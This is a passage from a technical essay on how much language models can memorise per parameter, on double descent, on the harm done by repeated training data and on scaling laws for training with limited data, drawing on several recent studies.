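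Curth and colleagues dispute the assumption that a model with more parameters is always more complex, but they do not dispute such errors. They also suggest using their count of effective parameters to choose among models with zero training error. The count needs no labels for the new inputs, and it helped them choose well in a boosting experiment. This method can fail with the perceptron. Of the three students in the table with more weights than examples, the one with 10,000 weights has by far the fewest effective parameters, but its error is 0.92, compared with 0.70 for the student with 2,000. The count measures sensitivity to noise and does not measure what the student has failed to learn about the teacher.

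## Measurements on language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which it released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. If each token counted as one example, this would be the model's load ratio, far above the perceptron's threshold of 1.

A model that goes through its data once also has no chance to fit them exactly. It predicts each token before training on it, so its training loss is in effect a test loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for this situation, the Chinchilla law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

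loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of language. The loss falls steadily as either N or D grows, so the formula cannot produce a peak.

### Why a token is not an example

In a linear perceptron, each example puts one constraint on the weights and so removes one degree of freedom. In a language model, a token removes almost none if general knowledge of the language already predicts it, as with "York" after "New" in many texts, while a digit in a random serial number removes much more. Neighbouring tokens also share most of their context, so they are far from independent. A better measure of load than the number of tokens per weight is therefore the bits of information in the data divided by the bits the model can store.

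The perceptron's capacity can also be expressed in bits. Each random sign is one bit, so Cover's limit of α = 2 is 2 bits per weight.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured the same quantity for small transformers. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore contains 11 bits, and each sequence contains 704. There is no rule to learn, so a model can predict the tokens only by storing them. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, identifying that token takes 1 more bit, so the model has stored the other 10.

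The total number of bits stored over the whole training set grew with the size of the set and then levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the maximum as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. The average capacity was 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the memory for each parameter increased capacity by only 9%.

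### Double descent at full capacity

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, again in sequences of 64 tokens and with duplicates removed. The test loss rose as the training set grew towards a model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the data contained more bits than the model could store. This is sample-wise double descent, with bits of data per bit of capacity in place of the load ratio. The evidence for the peak's location is fairly strong, because the capacity estimate came from separate experiments on random tokens.

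They suggest that a model short of space has to share information between sequences, which leads it to learn general patterns. Another possible cause, seen in the perceptron, is that the fit becomes extremely sensitive just as exact fitting becomes impossible. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

These experiments are also far from normal training. The random-token runs lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. Over that many steps, a model trains on each sequence in a set of 100,000 about 20,000 times. Test loss began to fall at roughly that set size in the text experiments.

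Llama 3 8B is far from this transition. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives 2.0 nats, or 2.9 bits, as a typical loss per token for a model with 800 million parameters. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens contain about 43 trillion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model's 8 billion parameters can store 29 billion bits, roughly 1/1,500 of that.

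### What sets the number of bits per parameter

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used nearly the same method and obtained only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, and each example had a single random label. They trained with a weight decay of 1.0 and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Both make memorising harder. They trained for at most 5,000 passes through the data and scored the final network, even if it had stored more earlier in training. They did not vary these choices one at a time in their capacity measurements, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the low figure. They describe their figures as the storage their models achieved, not as an upper limit for the architecture.

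Training time has a large effect on capacity. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, and *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) summarises their results. The models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training made little difference, while rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model's capacity was only 1.3 times as high, so capacity depends much more on how many parameters a model has than on how many it uses at once.

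In a third study, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) generated random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest transformer that could recall every one. With 1,560 facts or more, these transformers stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

| Measurement | Data | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
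| Morris and colleagues | random token sequences | 1 million steps | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, all recalled | up to 40,000 passes, many settings tuned | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 1,000 passes | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 100 passes | 1 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | up to 5,000 passes, strong weight decay, dropout | 0.785 |

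The top two rows measure slightly different things. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model had stored, even when the training set was too large to fit completely. Basareh and colleagues counted only training sets that a model had fitted completely, so their measurement is closer to an interpolation threshold.

The result also depends on which parameters we count. In the largest test by Basareh and colleagues, with 49,920 facts, 99% of the parameters were in the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. The rest of the network had 4,617 parameters, and counting only those would give about 150 bits per parameter.

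In another test, the number of facts stayed at 9,216 while the vocabulary shrank from 9,217 tokens to 192. The smallest sufficient width rose from 6 to about 45. The network needed more parameters elsewhere to make up for the smaller vocabulary table, so its capacity, counting every parameter, fell only from about 2.2 bits per parameter to 1.8.

The number of parameters needed outside the table also depended on tuning. When Basareh and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, it had to grow roughly as the number of facts to the power 1.5. When they also tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, it grew only as the square of the logarithm of the number of facts.

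### Slow memorisation near capacity

Two of these studies found that memorising slows down as a model fills up, as we would expect from the perceptron. Basareh and colleagues report that training slowed dramatically as the width approached the smallest width that worked. Song and Ye fitted a formula to the number of passes needed to memorise random labels, about 12e^(11f), where f is the fraction of capacity the labels use. The formula gives 37 passes at 10% of capacity and about 3,100 at 50%.

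The perceptron's settling time increases only about fivefold between α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, so the transformers slow down much more steeply. The formula is an empirical fit to fractions up to 51%, so it can't show whether the time diverges at full capacity.

Song and Ye also found that spare capacity doesn't guarantee memorisation. Some small transformers could have memorised their modular-arithmetic examples but learned the rule without a delay. In these models, learning the rule took fewer passes than memorising an equal amount of random data. Capacity in bits indicates whether a model can fit its examples exactly, but whether it memorises them or learns the rule also depends on which is faster.

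### Pretraining on 200 million tokens

Pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from general text, has usually relied on a large supply of new data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. To study what happens when data run short, they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on just 200 million tokens of web text. The largest model had 0.14 tokens per parameter, 140 times fewer than the Chinchilla rule of 20.

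The first experiments used the standard weight decay of 0.1, with the learning rate and number of passes over the data tuned for each model size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model. Too many passes also raised the test loss.

These runs show a rise in test loss but no second descent. By a rough estimate, the threshold could lie within the range of sizes tested. At about 5 bits per token, which corresponds to the losses in this study, the training set contains roughly 1 billion bits. A capacity of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter would put the threshold between about 280 and 500 million parameters. But models need far longer training to reach those capacities, and choosing the best number of passes stops a model before it fits all the training data. Four sizes are too few to tell whether the rise leads to a peak and a second descent or is ordinary overfitting.

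*Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) reports model-size double descent in language models trained on limited text, both in ordinary next-token models and in diffusion models, which learn to repair corrupted passages. The diffusion models needed many more passes over the text before double descent appeared.

Kim and colleagues removed the rise in test loss by tuning weight decay together with the other settings. The best values were 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for the two largest models; the last is about 30 times the standard value. The test loss then fell steadily with size. Their fitted curve falls from about 3.78 nats at 150 million parameters to 3.47 at 1.4 billion, and approaches 3.43 for an infinitely large model. They connect this with the theory that linear regression shows no such rise when the ridge penalty is chosen optimally.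 The agreement is encouraging, but strong weight decay would also help if the original rise were ordinary overfitting.

Averaging several models lowered the loss further. The average of three 300-million-parameter models, which differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, had a loss below the limit of 3.43. With settings chosen for large groups, the estimated limit as more models were added was 3.27. The best settings for a group used more passes over the data and less weight decay than those for a single model, so each member overfitted more.

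As with the image-recognition networks, this benefit fits random-feature models better than the perceptron. Kim and colleagues cite a theory in which each network learns only some of the useful features and a group covers more of them. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of larger models and larger groups.

### Documents that appear many times

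A model can also become able to fit a small part of its data exactly. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues trained language models on 100 billion tokens, mostly text that appeared once. In their main experiments, 10% of the tokens came from a small set of repeated text. Repeating a large set a few times or a tiny set very many times did little harm, but intermediate cases did severe damage. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform about as well as one with 340 to 400 million.

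The damage was worst around the point where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, the test loss of some models fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, there was a long plateau instead of a rise. The data had no added label noise, but a model can't predict exactly how a passage continues, and this unpredictability can have the same effect.

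Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage with rough arithmetic. Suppose memorising the repeated 10% lowers its loss to zero but raises the loss on everything else from 2.0 to 2.2, as if the model were half the size. The average training loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorising even though the model gets worse at new text. They suspect the peak occurs where the repeated text is small enough to memorise but large enough to fill much of the model's capacity.

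Repeated data harmed copying more than general performance. In one test, a model had to continue a paragraph that it had just seen several times. When 3% of the training tokens were repeated, performance on this test fell to that of a model three times smaller, while the general test loss matched that of a model at most 1.15 times smaller. Induction heads, which are internal components that support copying, also deteriorated.

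### The worst number of repeats

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with training budgets closer to current practice. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. Repeated documents always supplied 10% of the tokens, so changing the number of repeats did not change the total computation. For example, they could repeat 1% of the data 10 times or 0.01% of it 1,000 times. The test documents appeared nowhere in training.

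The test loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, at 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repeats. Because loss falls slowly as computation increases, even a small rise in loss takes a lot of extra computation to make up. At 20 tokens per parameter, the worst setting wasted the equivalent of 19% of the computation for the smallest model and 33% for the largest. These percentages are less certain than the existence of the peak, since they depend on a curve fitted to only six runs and each setting had just one training run.

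The largest model did worst with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens, and the smallest with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens. These sets are too small to fill the models. At a little over 4 bits per token, 4.5 million tokens contain about 20 million bits, less than 2% of what 344 million parameters can store at 3.6 bits each. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the share is only 6%. The corresponding range in the earlier experiment by Hernandez and colleagues is 10% to 36%, which fits their explanation better.

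Chudnovsky and colleagues also found that the worst number of repeats hardly depended on training length, so the size of the repeated set at the peak grew in proportion to training length. If the peak occurred where the repeated set filled a fixed share of the model's capacity, that size would have stayed the same in longer runs, and the number of repeats would have risen. How often a model sees each document therefore seems to matter more here than how much of the model the documents could fill.

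### Regression with duplicated examples

Chudnovsky and colleagues worked out a linear regression version of the peak to show that it doesn't require a transformer. The student has N weights and lacks some of the teacher's inputs, which again act as label noise of variance M. The training set has n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each.

Repeating an example differs from adding new ones because every copy contains the same error. Errors in independent examples partly cancel, but r identical errors add up. If C₁ is the sum of input correlations over the single examples and C₂ the sum over one copy of each repeated example, the average test error for given inputs is

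M × [1 + trace of (C₁ + rC₂)⁻¹(C₁ + r²C₂)(C₁ + rC₂)⁻¹].

A matrix's trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. Least squares gives the repeated examples a weight of r, but their errors contribute in proportion to r².

The perceptron transition appears when r is very large. The student then has to fit the repeated examples exactly before it can use the others. For a large student with d below N and enough single examples to determine the remaining weights, the test error approaches

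M × [N/(N − d)] × [n/(n − N + d)].

This diverges as d approaches N, when there is one repeated example per weight. The student can have plenty of data overall and still be at the threshold for the part of the data that dominates its training. With fewer repeats, the examples that appear only once limit the effect much as a ridge penalty would, so the peak is finite.

The result for a fixed share of repeats looks more like the language-model experiments. The table applies the error formula to a student with 1,000 weights and 100,000 training examples, 10% of which are repeats. The last column shows how far the error exceeds M, as a fraction of M.

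| Copies of each repeated example | Different repeated examples | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.012 |

With 10 copies, the student absorbs only about 9% of the error in each repeated example, and with 100 copies about half. With 1,000 copies it absorbs over 90%, but only 10 examples are repeated, which limits the harm. The harm is greatest near n/N copies, which is 90 here.

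This explains why the peak lies in the middle, but not how it moves in language models. In the regression, the worst number of copies grows with the number of single examples per weight and doesn't otherwise depend on the student's size. In the language models, the worst number of copies fell almost in inverse proportion to model size and barely changed with tokens per parameter. Chudnovsky and colleagues found only a weak dependence on the number of single examples in the regressions they simulated. The dependence is stronger in this example, where the repeats make up a fixed tenth of a large training set.

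### When data run short

Some recent scaling laws include the cost of repeating an entire training set. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes were almost as good as new data, and that by 40 passes repeating was worthless. Its formula lets the benefit of extra passes shrink to nothing but never lets them do harm. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty that does. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to

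(number of extra passes) / (unique tokens per parameter).

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training on repeated data with training on an equal amount of new data. Repetition increased the loss by about 0.02z^1.07 bits per byte of text, where z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. This denominator is a load ratio, with tokens in place of examples. By this formula, four passes (three extra) would add about 0.003 bits per byte at 20 unique tokens per parameter and about 0.07 at 1 token per parameter.

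The best number of passes over a fixed dataset depends on model size. Chai and Xiong found that with 1 billion unique tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the data along with the model, the best number hardly changed.

The studies disagree about how large a model to train on a fixed amount of text. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. For the same number of tokens, Lovelace and colleagues recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. They trained that model, and it did better than a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten passes with the same computation. The two groups used different text and training methods, which may account for the difference.

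A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained on 500 million unique tokens has 0.23 tokens per parameter. If a model can store 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter and each token carries about 3 bits, it could in principle memorise its data below roughly 0.7 to 1.2 tokens per parameter. But three passes over the data are far too few to do so. A developer who follows either law would stop training long before the model fits the data exactly, and strong weight decay would move the model further from an exact fit. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced their penalty by about 70%.

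For a model with 8 billion parameters, the threshold would be at roughly 5 to 10 billion unique tokens. The supply of general web text far exceeds that, but specialised collections can be much smaller. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) continued the training of a language model on 100 million tokens of mathematics mixed with a larger amount of general text. Thirty passes through the mathematics gave much better results than one, but performance got worse as training continued towards 180. A collection of 100 million tokens contains about 300 million bits, which 150 million parameters could store at 2 bits each.

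The threshold is therefore most likely to matter in practice when a large model is trained for many passes over a small dataset with weak weight decay. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies another remedy, altering the text on each pass so that the model never trains on exactly the same data twice. It is still unclear whether test loss would fall again after a long enough run. The penalties in both scaling laws only increase with model size and number of passes, so neither law can describe a second descent, and the runs they are based on lasted at most 16 passes.
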